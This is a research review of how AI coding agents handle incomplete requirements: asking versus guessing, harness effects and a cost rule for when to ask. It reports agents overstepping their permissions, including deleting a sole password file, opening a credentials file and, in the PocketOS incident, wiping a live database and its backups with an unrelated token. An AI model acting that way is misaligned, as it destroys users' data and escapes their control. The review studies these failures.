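The same model can ask questions at quite different rates in different harnesses. With the same jobs and prompts, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of its runs under OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% under OpenCode. Haiku 4.5 varied less, asking in 38.3% of its runs under OpenCode and in 44.5% under Claude Code.

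Ji and colleagues conjecture that the reason is whether the harness gives the model a tool for asking the user, as it does for editing files. Without one, a model that hesitates has to come up with the idea of asking on its own, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode often stopped with a plan or a dry run. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding the tool to one harness or removing it from another, and the two products differ in many other ways.

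They advise people to choose a harness with such a tool, but their totals give a reason to expect less from it than the tripled question rate suggests. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.2% of runs under OpenCode and 32.6% under Codex, while its safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5% and its deferrals from 25.7% to 18.6%. On balance, the extra questions replaced dry runs and correct actions, and the number of wrong actions stayed about the same. A question is still better for the user than a silent stop, because the user can answer it, but the tool doesn't seem to have prompted questions when this model was about to do something wrong.

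A harness that restricts the agent may do more. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the unrequested actions that agents take when given a harmless request. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory containing some rubbish, two project files and the only copy of a live system's passwords, in a file with "old" in its name. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products deleted the passwords.

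Across the whole set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took at least one unauthorised action in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. The other two models they ran in all four harnesses also had their lowest rates in OpenHands. OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the other harnesses, though Qu and colleagues gave it a longer time limit and excluded runs that exceeded that limit.

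The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high. When two people rechecked a sample of 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 violations that the automatic scoring had flagged and found none that it had missed. This overcounting is unlikely to explain a gap between 1.1% and 27.7%.

Qu and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more than the model, while Ji and colleagues call the tendency to seek confirmation primarily a property of the model. Both can be right because they measured different things. Whether an agent asks a question depends a good deal on its model, but a harness that pauses before a deletion protects the file even if the model doesn't ask.

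Harnesses also seem to affect how much an agent finds out before it starts coding. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents had established before coding with a checked list of what they needed to know. Averaged over six models, agents in Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, against 65.6% in Codex and 43.8% in OpenCode. Coverage of constraints and how to validate the change was lower, at 41.6%, 37.1% and 24.8% respectively. An agent that has not established a constraint is guessing, though it may still satisfy the constraint by luck or habit.

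### What the instructions say

Qu and colleagues tested whether writing down an agent's permissions stops it from guessing about them. They used 76 pairs of scenarios with prompts that were identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which set out what the agent was allowed to do. For GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the share of runs with an unauthorised action rose from 0.0% with the block (none of 76) to 17.1% without it (13 of 76). The share rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

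The jump from 0% to 17.1% in the paper's abstract comes from 76 scenarios that Qu and colleagues chose by hand, and they acknowledge that it is an upper bound for situations that are especially sensitive to consent. In the larger set of 500 scenarios, they varied how explicit the permission was together with four other features, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files. Saying nothing about permission, rather than stating explicitly what was out of scope, made a difference of 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 for MiniMax-M2.7, too small to distinguish from chance.

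Results on the small set were also unstable. Two rounds of MiniMax-M2.7 runs without the consent block gave rates of 6.6% and 21.1%. With the lower figure, most of the effect for that model disappears. An explicit boundary probably does reduce overreach, at least where the agent would otherwise tend to overstep, but these results don't justify expecting one paragraph to cut the share of runs with a violation by 17 percentage points in ordinary work.

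*SNARE* (2026) extends this line of testing and varies whether permission is explicitly given, explicitly denied or not mentioned. It reports that the same kind of overreach appears or disappears depending on the wording. In one run with no permission given, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code went beyond the database files it needed, opened a credentials file, and copied the live database's address into its code. SNARE runs more tests on the combinations where failures turn up, so it is good at finding such cases but unsuitable for estimating how common they are.

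Instructions can also make agents more or less likely to ask questions. In Ambig-SWE, a benchmark of incomplete programming tasks, agents did not ask unless prompted to, while OpenAI's sample prompts for autonomous work discourage questions. A low rate of questions may therefore reflect the operator's explicit instructions as much as the model itself.

A rule against guessing does not reliably stop agents from guessing either, judging by an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental and other rental businesses. In 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, Crane said that the agent had encountered a credential mismatch during a routine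 task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token from an unrelated file, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It also listed the rules it had broken. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that Crane said these matched both Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project's rules, and that both safeguards had failed at the same time.

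This account comes from Crane. HotHardware estimated that three months of data were lost, but Crane later confirmed that the company had recovered its data, according to Financial Express. The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce an explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. If the confession is accurate, the missing fact was in Railway's documentation, and the agent could have found it there before changing anything.

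### Training

Many researchers suspect that agents guess because their developers reward them for finishing. Li and colleagues blamed benchmarks that score only the finished program. Ji and colleagues write that rewarding completion selects for acting over holding back, and they recommend training that rewards agents for asking when the target is unclear and for acting when it is clear. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, observed the model making unexpected decisions when it met small problems or unclear instructions. Lim and Neo report the company's speculation that the model's excessive initiative comes from training on long tasks.

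The explanation is plausible. If an agent is rewarded only when a task passes, and nobody answers its questions during training, asking can only slow it down. But neither Ji and colleagues nor Lim and Neo tested this, and Moonshot presents its own version as speculation.

There is better evidence for the weaker claim that the choice of model affects how often an agent asks. Under the same OpenCode harness, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. The deep research study bears more directly on training, because it compares DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 using the same harness and tools. DR Tulu, which was trained specifically for deep research, asked about the vaguest questions in at most 1.0% of cases, while the general-purpose GPT-5.4 asked in 12.6–18.1%. Wen and colleagues note that developers typically train such agents on complete questions, so an agent may rarely have seen one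 that required it to go back to the user. But DR Tulu is also a much smaller model from a different developer, and either fact could account for some of the difference.

Wen and colleagues also found that when a question lost its scope, the agents' search terms drew less on the user's words and more on terms that appeared in neither the question nor anything the agents had retrieved. They interpret this as the agents filling the gap from their training. A coding agent with no refund policy to consult might likewise build whatever refund rule was most common in the code it learned from. That would also explain why several agents could agree on $36 without any information about what the shop wanted.

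Training can change how often an agent asks. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that teaches an agent to weigh the value of a clarifying question. On a set of general instructions, again not about software, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. It was also the best at telling vague instructions from complete ones, scoring 83.95%. Other methods that asked roughly as often were noticeably worse at this, so a developer who simply rewarded questions could end up with an agent that asks at the wrong times.

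A new reward can make agents ask more questions, but this does not prove that the old reward discouraged them from asking. To show that, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for finishing and the other for both finishing and asking well-placed questions. They would then have to give both copies the same incomplete requirements in the same harness.

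## Whether agents notice that something is missing

Rewarding agents for asking questions can help only with the gaps they notice. An agent that builds the $36 refund may have considered both rules and picked one, or it may never have thought of the second. The program is the same either way, so researchers need other evidence. They have compared several programs written by the same model, removed details from instructions to see whether agents ask for them, and checked how much of the information missing from a bug report agents work out on their own.

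### Disagreement between programs

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early method, detected ambiguity by comparing program outputs, so the model did not have to notice it. The system had a model write several programs for the same requirement and ran them on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, it treated the requirement as ambiguous and showed the model one program from each group with matching outputs. The model then used the differences between these programs to write its questions. For example, if one program sorted a list in ascending order and another in descending order, the model could ask which order the user wanted. If all the outputs matched, the system returned one of the programs without asking anything.

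With GPT-4, this check flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems. After people answered the model's questions, the share of problems solved rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. These people could always answer because Mu and colleagues showed them each problem's tests with the expected outputs. A shop owner who has never thought about the refund rule has no such tests to consult.

The method assumes that a model given an unclear requirement will write programs that behave differently. But all the samples come from the same model, so they may all interpret the requirement the same way. If every program refunds $36, the system will classify the refund sentence as clear. It can also miss a gap when the programs differ, because it compares them only on the inputs it generates. Unless one of those inputs is a return that takes the order below $100, the two refund rules will produce the same results.

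In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous requirements made models' programs disagree more often, though most pairs still agreed. They rewrote programming tasks so that each had two or more readings, had models write five programs for every version, and compared the test results of each pair. On 164 tasks whose rewrites people had checked individually, GPT-4's programs disagreed in 14.09% of pairs when the requirement was clear and 28.29% when it was ambiguous. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 6.83% and 17.45%.

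These rates limit how many ambiguous requirements the method could catch. Five programs make ten pairs, and if even one program's test results differ from those of the other four, at least four pairs differ. An average of 28.29% therefore means that GPT-4's programs differed on at most 71% of the ambiguous requirements (28.29 ÷ 40) and got the same test results on the rest. For DeepSeek-V3, the limit is 44%. Comparing outputs, as Mu and colleagues did, might catch somewhat more, since two programs can fail the same test in different ways.

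Models asked directly whether a requirement is ambiguous make the opposite error and flag clear requirements too. When Yang and colleagues tried this, Claude 3.5 flagged 97.0% of the requirements that contained an ambiguous word, but only 50.8% of its flags were correct. A model that flagged everything would score about 50%. Some of the incorrect flags may have been reasonable, because the "clear" versions had also lost their worked examples. On another set of tasks, the model flagged 73.2% of the requirements with ambiguous grammar without finding the ambiguous words, so an agent in that position would know that it should ask something but not what to ask.

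### Bug reports with the details removed

The models in those experiments wrote short functions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could search a whole repository and run its code. The study started with 500 GitHub issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had already judged that each issue contained enough information to solve it. GPT-4o then wrote a short version of each issue, under instructions to convey the general problem but leave out what an agent would need to fix it.

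The agents worked in three settings:

- In *Full*, the agent got the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, with nobody to ask.
- In *Hidden*, it got only the short version, also with nobody to ask.
- In *Interaction*, it got the short version and could question a simulated user. GPT-4o played this user, with the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change. If the answer was not there, it replied that it didn't have the information.

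To test detection, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either the full or the short version of an issue and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. An agent was right if it asked about a short issue or started a full one without asking, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They repeated the test with three prompts. In the neutral one, they invited the agent to ask questions if anything was unclear. In the strongest, they told it that its success depended on having every relevant detail.

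| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, moderate encouragement | Accuracy, strong encouragement | Short issues it didn't ask about, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 57% |

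The paper's reported accuracies, 89% for Sonnet 4 and 84% for Sonnet 3.5, are each model's best result across the three prompts. Sonnet 4 reached 89% only when strongly encouraged to ask questions. With the neutral prompt, which is closer to how most people would set up an agent, it went ahead without asking on 44% of the short issues, which lacked essential details. Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement, but it also asked needlessly about 24% of the full issues. Encouragement made DeepSeek-v2 worse. With moderate encouragement, Llama asked about 91% of the short issues and 95% of the full ones, so its questions are not evidence that it noticed a gap.

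This experiment measures whether agents ask about a gap, so an agent that noticed one and guessed counts as having missed it. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything under any prompt, but a record of its reasoning in the Hidden setting suggests that it sometimes noticed the gaps it was filling. Given a short issue about how a program should interpret two-digit years, the model recalled several published conventions, decided that the program's existing cutoff was the problem, and chose a replacement that turned out to be correct. A user who saw only the finished code would not know that the model had made a choice.

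### What the answers were worth

The figures on the benefit of asking come from a separate experiment in which the agents didn't have to notice that details were missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told them in the prompt that the user had hidden details and instructed them to ask for these in at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder still tended not to ask, so the researchers added a compulsory question stage before it could start work.

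All six models solved significantly more issues in Interaction than in Hidden. The largest improvement, "up to 74%", is relative, so an agent that solved 30 of 100 issues without answers would solve about 52 after a 74% gain.

The benefit can also be measured by comparing Interaction with Full. Sonnet 4's success rate on short issues with answers was 89% of its success rate on full issues. The share was up to 80% for Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama. Sonnet 4's 89% accuracy at detection is a separate figure. It covers the model's own decisions about whether to ask, whereas in Interaction the model was told to ask. With the neutral prompt, it would have gone without answers on nearly half of the short issues.

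The agents' questions differed more in usefulness than in number. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but they got almost the same amount of information, judging by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of what the agent knew. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. In one case, the short issue included only the fact that a method failed on a certain kind of input, and Sonnet 3.5 asked which method. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would not know. Llama asked general questions, such as whether there were known workarounds, and learned the least.

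The simulated user could name the files that needed changing, which few people who report a bug can do. Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.52% of the issues for which it obtained file names, against 37.94% of the others. The difference was smaller for Sonnet 4 (67.24% against 60.82%), which was better at finding where to make changes by itself. Since these two models obtained file names for only about one issue in ten, the file names can't explain most of their overall gain.

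### How real incomplete issues differ

Vijayvargiya and colleagues made their incomplete issues by summarising complete ones, which real users don't do. To check how much this matters, they compared the summaries with issues that reviewers had marked as underspecified in the original collection. The real issues more often contained code, error messages, references to particular files, steps for reproducing the fault, links and half-finished thoughts. No feature was more common in the summaries, which left more out and kept on average only about 18% of the words in the full issue.

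Some real issues give just as little detail. One in the comparison asks only for text output for a type of mathematical function. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also point out that the agents couldn't have followed the missing links anyway. The researchers did not test agents on real incomplete issues because nobody has written complete versions of them, so the simulated user would have no verified information to reveal.

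The detection scores are probably too high for ordinary work, because an agent can identify a two-sentence summary by its length and vagueness alone. A real specification for the shop might be ten careful pages long and still omit what happens when a return takes an order below $100, and nothing about its appearance would alert the agent to the gap. The gain from interaction is probably too high as well, because a real issue that includes an error message gives the agent more to work with before it asks anything.

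### Newer models and smaller gaps

The models in Ambig-SWE are now several generations old. Two benchmarks from 2026 include somewhat newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the benchmarks' results at first seem to conflict on whether the problem still exists.

In ClarEval, Li and colleagues made three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems. One left out the goal, one left out technical premises, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one. Eleven models and agents replied to the resulting 2,250 instructions. The questions in their first replies covered 77% to 87% of what the annotators thought an agent needed to find out about the user's intentions. GPT5-Coder did best. It also asked about 66.1% of the missing technical premises in its first reply, and recovered 95.1% of them over a longer conversation. Li and colleagues conclude that detecting ambiguity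 is largely solved for standard tasks.

I don't think Li and colleagues' experiment can support that conclusion. Every instruction in it was incomplete, and the prompt encouraged the agents to ask for clarification. An agent that always asked about the goal, the inputs and the constraints would do well without noticing that anything was missing. To rule this out, they would have needed to mix in complete instructions and count the unnecessary questions, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did.

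In Li and colleagues' tests, when GPT-4o wrote code without asking questions, it solved 10.37% of the problems with missing premises, 9.76% of those with a missing goal and 6.71% of those with a vague term, compared with 89.02% when the gaps were filled. The differences between the three types are small, but vague terms were also the hardest for most of the models. Li and colleagues suggest that agents recognise missing information more easily than a word that is too loose, such as "organize". "Refund" is that sort of word, since the sentence reads well without a definition.

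In *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students removed one to three facts by hand from each of 419 programming problems and wrote the question that would recover each fact. At every turn, the model had to either ask one question or return its finished program. If its question matched one of the students', it got the answer. Otherwise it was told that there was no ambiguity on that point.

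Under these rules, the models asked few questions. The problems were missing 1.65 facts on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 0.70. In ClarEval, Sonnet 4.5's questions covered 85.2% of the users' intentions. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of ClarEval's high coverage came from encouraging the models to ask.

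The main score in ClarifyCodeBench uses the same discount for late questions as Li and colleagues' efficiency score. If hᵢ is 1 when turn i produces a new useful question and 0 otherwise, a model that asks n questions about K missing facts scores

Σ hᵢ/log₂(i + 1), summed over its n turns, divided by Σ 1/log₂(i + 1), summed over the first min(n, K) turns.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, at 0.30. GPT-5 scored 0.21 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.12. The formula is lenient in one respect, because a model that asks one useful question and stops gets 1 even if two more facts are missing. Fang and colleagues therefore also scored how close each model came to the ideal number of rounds, and DeepSeek-V3.2 again did best, with 0.50 out of 1.

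Asking more questions did not guarantee a high score. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per problem, more than the number of missing facts, but scored only 0.29 because many of its questions were irrelevant. Turning on Sonnet 4.5's extended thinking mode, which makes it reason more, slightly reduced the number of questions it asked and left its score at 0.12.

The models had most trouble when several facts were missing at once. With one gap, the best model asked the right question in 30% of problems. With two, the best model found both in only 8%, and with three, hardly any model ever found them all. One guess is that an answer to one question makes the requirement look settled. The pattern is worrying because real specifications seldom have only one gap.

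The models found some kinds of gap much more easily than others. Three of the five models asked about every missing rule on numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to order two items with the same score. These categories seem to contain only a few cases each, so the exact percentages mean little. Even so, the pattern resembles Ji and colleagues' finding that agents ask mainly about unclear targets. A missing precision is easy to see because the requirements already mention the number, whereas a model has to consider that two items could tie before it can notice that the rule for ties is missing.

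These scores may make the models look worse than they are, because some of the deletions didn't create a real gap. Fang and colleagues describe one failure on a problem in which a program adds cards to a stack and removes them. They deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove, but the remaining text implied this by saying that the stack begins with 100 cards and that there are at most 100 operations. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack. In another example, they removed a sample answer from a problem about finding the shortest palindrome, but the word "shortest" was still there, and the model ignored it. In both cases the model needed to read more carefully and didn't need to ask a question.

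The models' scores on the incomplete problems may also be inflated, because the original problems are public and a model may have learned the missing fact in training and not need to ask. Even with that possible advantage and the chance to ask, GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the incomplete problems, compared with 52.5% of the complete ones.

Fang and colleagues tested models without tools. A coding agent could search a repository or run a program before deciding what it didn't know, so it might do better.

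### Requirements that nobody wrote down

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) avoids artificial gaps by using real issues as users wrote them. This is the benchmark in which agents in Claude Code established more before coding than agents in Codex or OpenCode. It contains 163 issues from 31 Python and Java projects, and the projects' developers have since resolved all the issues. The agents ran on six models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. On average they solved 31.5% of the issues, and the best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, solved 49.7%.

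The benchmark is mainly about the *implicit requirement*, a fact that the programmer needs to make the right change but that the issue doesn't fully state. To find these facts, AI agents compared each issue with the code and with the change that the developers eventually accepted. They wrote each fact as a question and answer, another agent checked it against the evidence, and two researchers reviewed every one. Issues had an average of 4.53 such facts. The facts fall into six categories, which Zhou and colleagues based on interviews with ten experienced engineers: what the function is for, business rules, technical context, interfaces, code structure and naming, and the meaning of data structures.

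One issue concerns OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program. When a user imports a tab-separated file, the program trims spaces from the start and end of values even if the user has turned trimming off. The implicit requirement is that the fix should apply only to tab-separated files, not comma-separated ones.

A good engineer could probably infer this. The user complained only about tab-separated files, and engineers generally avoid changing behaviour that nobody has complained about. She could also import a comma-separated file to see whether it had the same fault. Naming conventions can usually be inferred from the surrounding code. Business rules are harder to infer, because the code may not contain the decision or the reason for it.

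Zhou and colleagues required evidence for every implicit requirement, but that evidence could include the developers' eventual change, which the coding agents never saw. They did not test whether engineers could work out the same requirements from the issue and the old code alone. Some of the requirements may therefore be decisions the developers made while fixing the problem. If the shop's refund feature were in the benchmark and its developers had chosen $28, the reference answer would be $28, even though nothing in the issue or the old code pointed to that amount. An agent that chose $36 would appear to have misunderstood the requirement.

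A judge model attributed each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. In the main result, misunderstood requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the model and harness, and were the largest category of failure for most combinations. People agreed with the judge on 46 of 50 sampled runs. But the rule favours the earliest stage, because a run with both a misunderstood requirement and faulty code counts only as a requirement failure. The agents also had nobody to ask, so one that noticed a gap and guessed wrong would be counted the same way as one that never noticed it.

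The agents were best at recovering the purpose and scope of a change, and worse at recovering facts that are more likely to be in the repository. In Codex, they covered 42.0% of the facts about code structure and 41.9% of those about the meaning of data structures. In Claude Code, their lowest score was 54.2%, for code structure. Agents could often fill these gaps by searching more thoroughly instead of asking a question.

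Low coverage doesn't prove that an agent missed a requirement, because these figures depend on what appears in the agent's recorded work. Agents in OpenCode showed the least evidence of planning for constraints and validation, but they solved 33.0% of the issues, compared with 32.8% for agents in Claude Code and 28.5% for those in Codex.

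## When a question is worth asking

An agent that has noticed a gap still has to decide whether to interrupt someone about it. Besides interruption and delay, Pu and colleagues list loss of trust as a drawback of asking too often. They think an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks, but they leave the calculation to later work. A simple rule can illustrate the calculation for one gap at a time. The numbers in the first example are invented.

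### A rule for a single gap

Suppose the agent's best reading of a requirement is right with probability p, and a wrong guess causes a loss of L. Asking a question causes a loss of c and gets a usable answer with probability a.

If the agent guesses, its expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it always pays c. With probability a the answer removes the risk, and with probability 1 − a the agent learns nothing and has to guess anyway. The expected cost of asking is therefore c + (1 − a)(1 − p)L, which is lower than the cost of guessing when

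a(1 − p)L > c

Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its reading, its user can answer 70% of its questions, and each question takes 15 minutes (0.25 hours). If a wrong guess would waste 8 hours, asking saves 0.7 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.56 hours on average, which is more than the 0.25 hours the question takes, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess would waste 1 hour, asking saves only 0.07 hours, so the agent should guess. Asking and guessing break even when a wrong guess would waste about 3.6 hours.

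In the shop's refund example, an agent with no reason to prefer either amount has p = 0.5, so asking is worthwhile once a mistake would waste more than about 43 minutes. L is a few minutes' work if someone discovers the mistake before release, and several hundred overpayments if they discover it afterwards. Stating the assumption in a report that the owner reads before release keeps L small without making the agent wait.

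### What the rule leaves out

Some mistakes can't be repaired. The rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 8,000 hours of work as equal to a certain loss of 8 hours, but a small company might survive only the second. A team can require confirmation before any irreversible action instead of trying to estimate such losses. This might not cause many interruptions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible, though Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and some may have been simulated. The harness should probably enforce the requirement, since Ji and colleagues found that a larger blast radius barely reduced agents' willingness to act.

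The agent's estimate of p can also be wrong. An agent that is 99% sure of its guess will value the question about the eight-hour mistake at 0.06 hours and skip it. If it is right only 60% of the time, the question is actually worth 2.24 hours. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that agents tend to be overconfident, which would make them ask too few questions.

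Matsnev's remedy is to have the model report two numbers at each step: its confidence in the next action, and its estimate of the probability that the request lacks a critical detail. The user can often supply a missing detail but can't help much when confidence is low because the choice is hard, as it may be when an agent is choosing among many similar products. When the second number reaches a threshold, the program running the agent makes the agent ask the user.

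Matsnev tested this in a simulated household where half the tasks were incomplete. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that were needed) and recall (the share of needed requests that it made). Averaged over five models, F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence number. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Under the earlier rule, an agent should ask when the chance of error, 1 − p, exceeds c/(aL). With the earlier values for a and c, this threshold is 4.5% for an eight-hour mistake and 36% for a one-hour mistake.

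Small gaps also add up. Suppose a specification has twenty independent gaps, and for each one the agent is 90% sure of its guess and a mistake would waste an hour. No single gap justifies a 15-minute question, but the agent has only a 12% chance of guessing all twenty correctly, and the answers are together worth 20 × 0.07 = 1.4 hours. If the owner can answer all twenty questions in one message in less time than that, the agent should ask them together.

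### How much an answer improves the result

The product a(1 − p) is the chance that a question turns a wrong guess into a right one. Researchers can estimate a similar quantity by running agents on incomplete tasks with and without a way to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this in Ambig-SWE, and answers helped every model. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues also counted the questions, so readers can compare the gain with the burden on the user.

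Each task was made incomplete in one of three ways: deleting a piece of information, replacing it with a vague reference such as "the file", or substituting a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". Vague references could be particularly hard for agents, which often made confident but wrong assumptions about them. Deletions were sometimes easier to notice. The final benchmark uses deletions of one or two pieces of information.

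Pu and colleagues then used repeated runs to sort the results into the classes described earlier. Of 233 candidates from a set of simulated office tasks, 146 had outcome-critical gaps, 54 had divergent gaps, 15 had benign gaps, and 18 were new tasks, which they dropped. From this set and two others, they chose 285 incomplete tasks to include a mix of the three remaining classes. Agents could question a simulated user that had the missing text. It answered questions about that text and told the agent to use its best judgment on everything else.

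The following results are for 100 tasks that involve choosing and using external tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Solved without asking | Solved with asking allowed | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
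| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

Gain per question is the rise in percentage points divided by the number of questions the model asked across the whole benchmark. GPT-5.2 gained as much as Sonnet 4.5 but asked far more questions, so its gain per question was less than half of Sonnet 4.5's.

A high gain per question is not a good goal by itself, because a model can get one by asking only the most obvious questions. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24, and asked in 18% of runs. It solved 36.5% of those tasks, while GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and solved 40.3%. Under the rule, an agent should keep asking until the burden of asking the next question outweighs its benefit, and that point can't be found from an average over all questions.

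Another experiment by Pu and colleagues comes closer. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on the tool tasks with different notes about how busy the user was, and measured the average share of checkpoints it passed per task.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
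| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting in a live session; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

A gain of 16.7 points over 300 runs is equivalent to about 50 more completed tasks, or 0.40 of a task for each of the 124 questions put to the busy user. Going from 186 questions to 266 added the equivalent of about seven tasks, or 0.09 per extra question. If a question takes 15 minutes, the busy user's questions are worth asking when a failed task wastes more than about 37 minutes, and the 80 extra ones only when it wastes more than about 2.9 hours. The differences between neighbouring rows may be partly due to chance, but the returns clearly diminish.

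The experiment also shows that this model can adjust to c when the prompt describes it. The evidence on L is less encouraging, although Ji and colleagues tested different models on different jobs.

Being able to ask questions helped agents more when more information was missing. When Pu and colleagues removed one piece of information from the tool tasks, being able to ask raised the share of tasks solved by 10.6 to 31.6 percentage points, depending on the model. When they removed two pieces, the increase was 27.4 to 41.9 points.

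The results on code repair were mixed. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and the share of incomplete tasks it solved rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, but it already solved 79% without help. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its checkpoint score rose by 7 points when the tool for asking was available. Answers could not have caused that rise, so the other models' gains of 4.9 to 8.1 points on the same measure are weak evidence that answers helped them. GPT-5.2's 22-point gain in solved tasks is stronger evidence.

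All of these figures probably overstate the value of asking a question in ordinary work, where a typical gap in a specification matters less. Pu and colleagues picked tasks that agents could do when fully specified, then removed information that seemed critical and hard to guess.

### Which facts matter, and which ones users can supply

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which missing facts reduce an agent's chance of fixing a bug. They divided the contents of bug reports into six categories, including error messages, expected behaviour, and details of how to implement the fix. They then had GPT-5 rewrite complete reports to omit some categories. On 700 of these rewritten reports, an agent that could not ask questions succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% when given the complete reports.

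The researchers used Shapley values to estimate how much each category present in a report contributed to a statistical model's prediction of whether the agent would succeed. Shapley values divide the prediction among the categories by averaging what each one adds across every possible order of adding them.

Error information had the highest average value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098) and expected behaviour (0.057). This order makes sense because an error message can point an agent to the right file, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the ranking as only indicative.

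They also argue that the information users omit most often is not the information agents most need. However, the paper's text says expected behaviour is missing from 65% of incomplete reports and error information from 33%, while its table reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most commonly missing category is also the most valuable one, and much of the mismatch disappears.

The ranking is based on reports of faults in existing software, where surrounding code and documentation often make the correct behaviour clear. Even if it is correct, it doesn't follow that agents should rarely ask what a program is supposed to do. The refund rule, for example, concerns expected behaviour in a new feature, and no error message could supply it.

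An agent gains nothing by asking for a fact the user doesn't know. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something specific that the user could see or do, such as "Which Python version?" A question like "What is the optimal version?" usually isn't answerable. Users can share an error trace but rarely know the order in which a program's internal components run. As models asked more questions, the share that users could answer fell and the success rate levelled off.

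They used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes clarifying questions, and compared it with two larger models on 250 incomplete reports. The same agent fixed the bugs in every case.

| Source of the questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Complete report, no questions | 0 | 41.6% |

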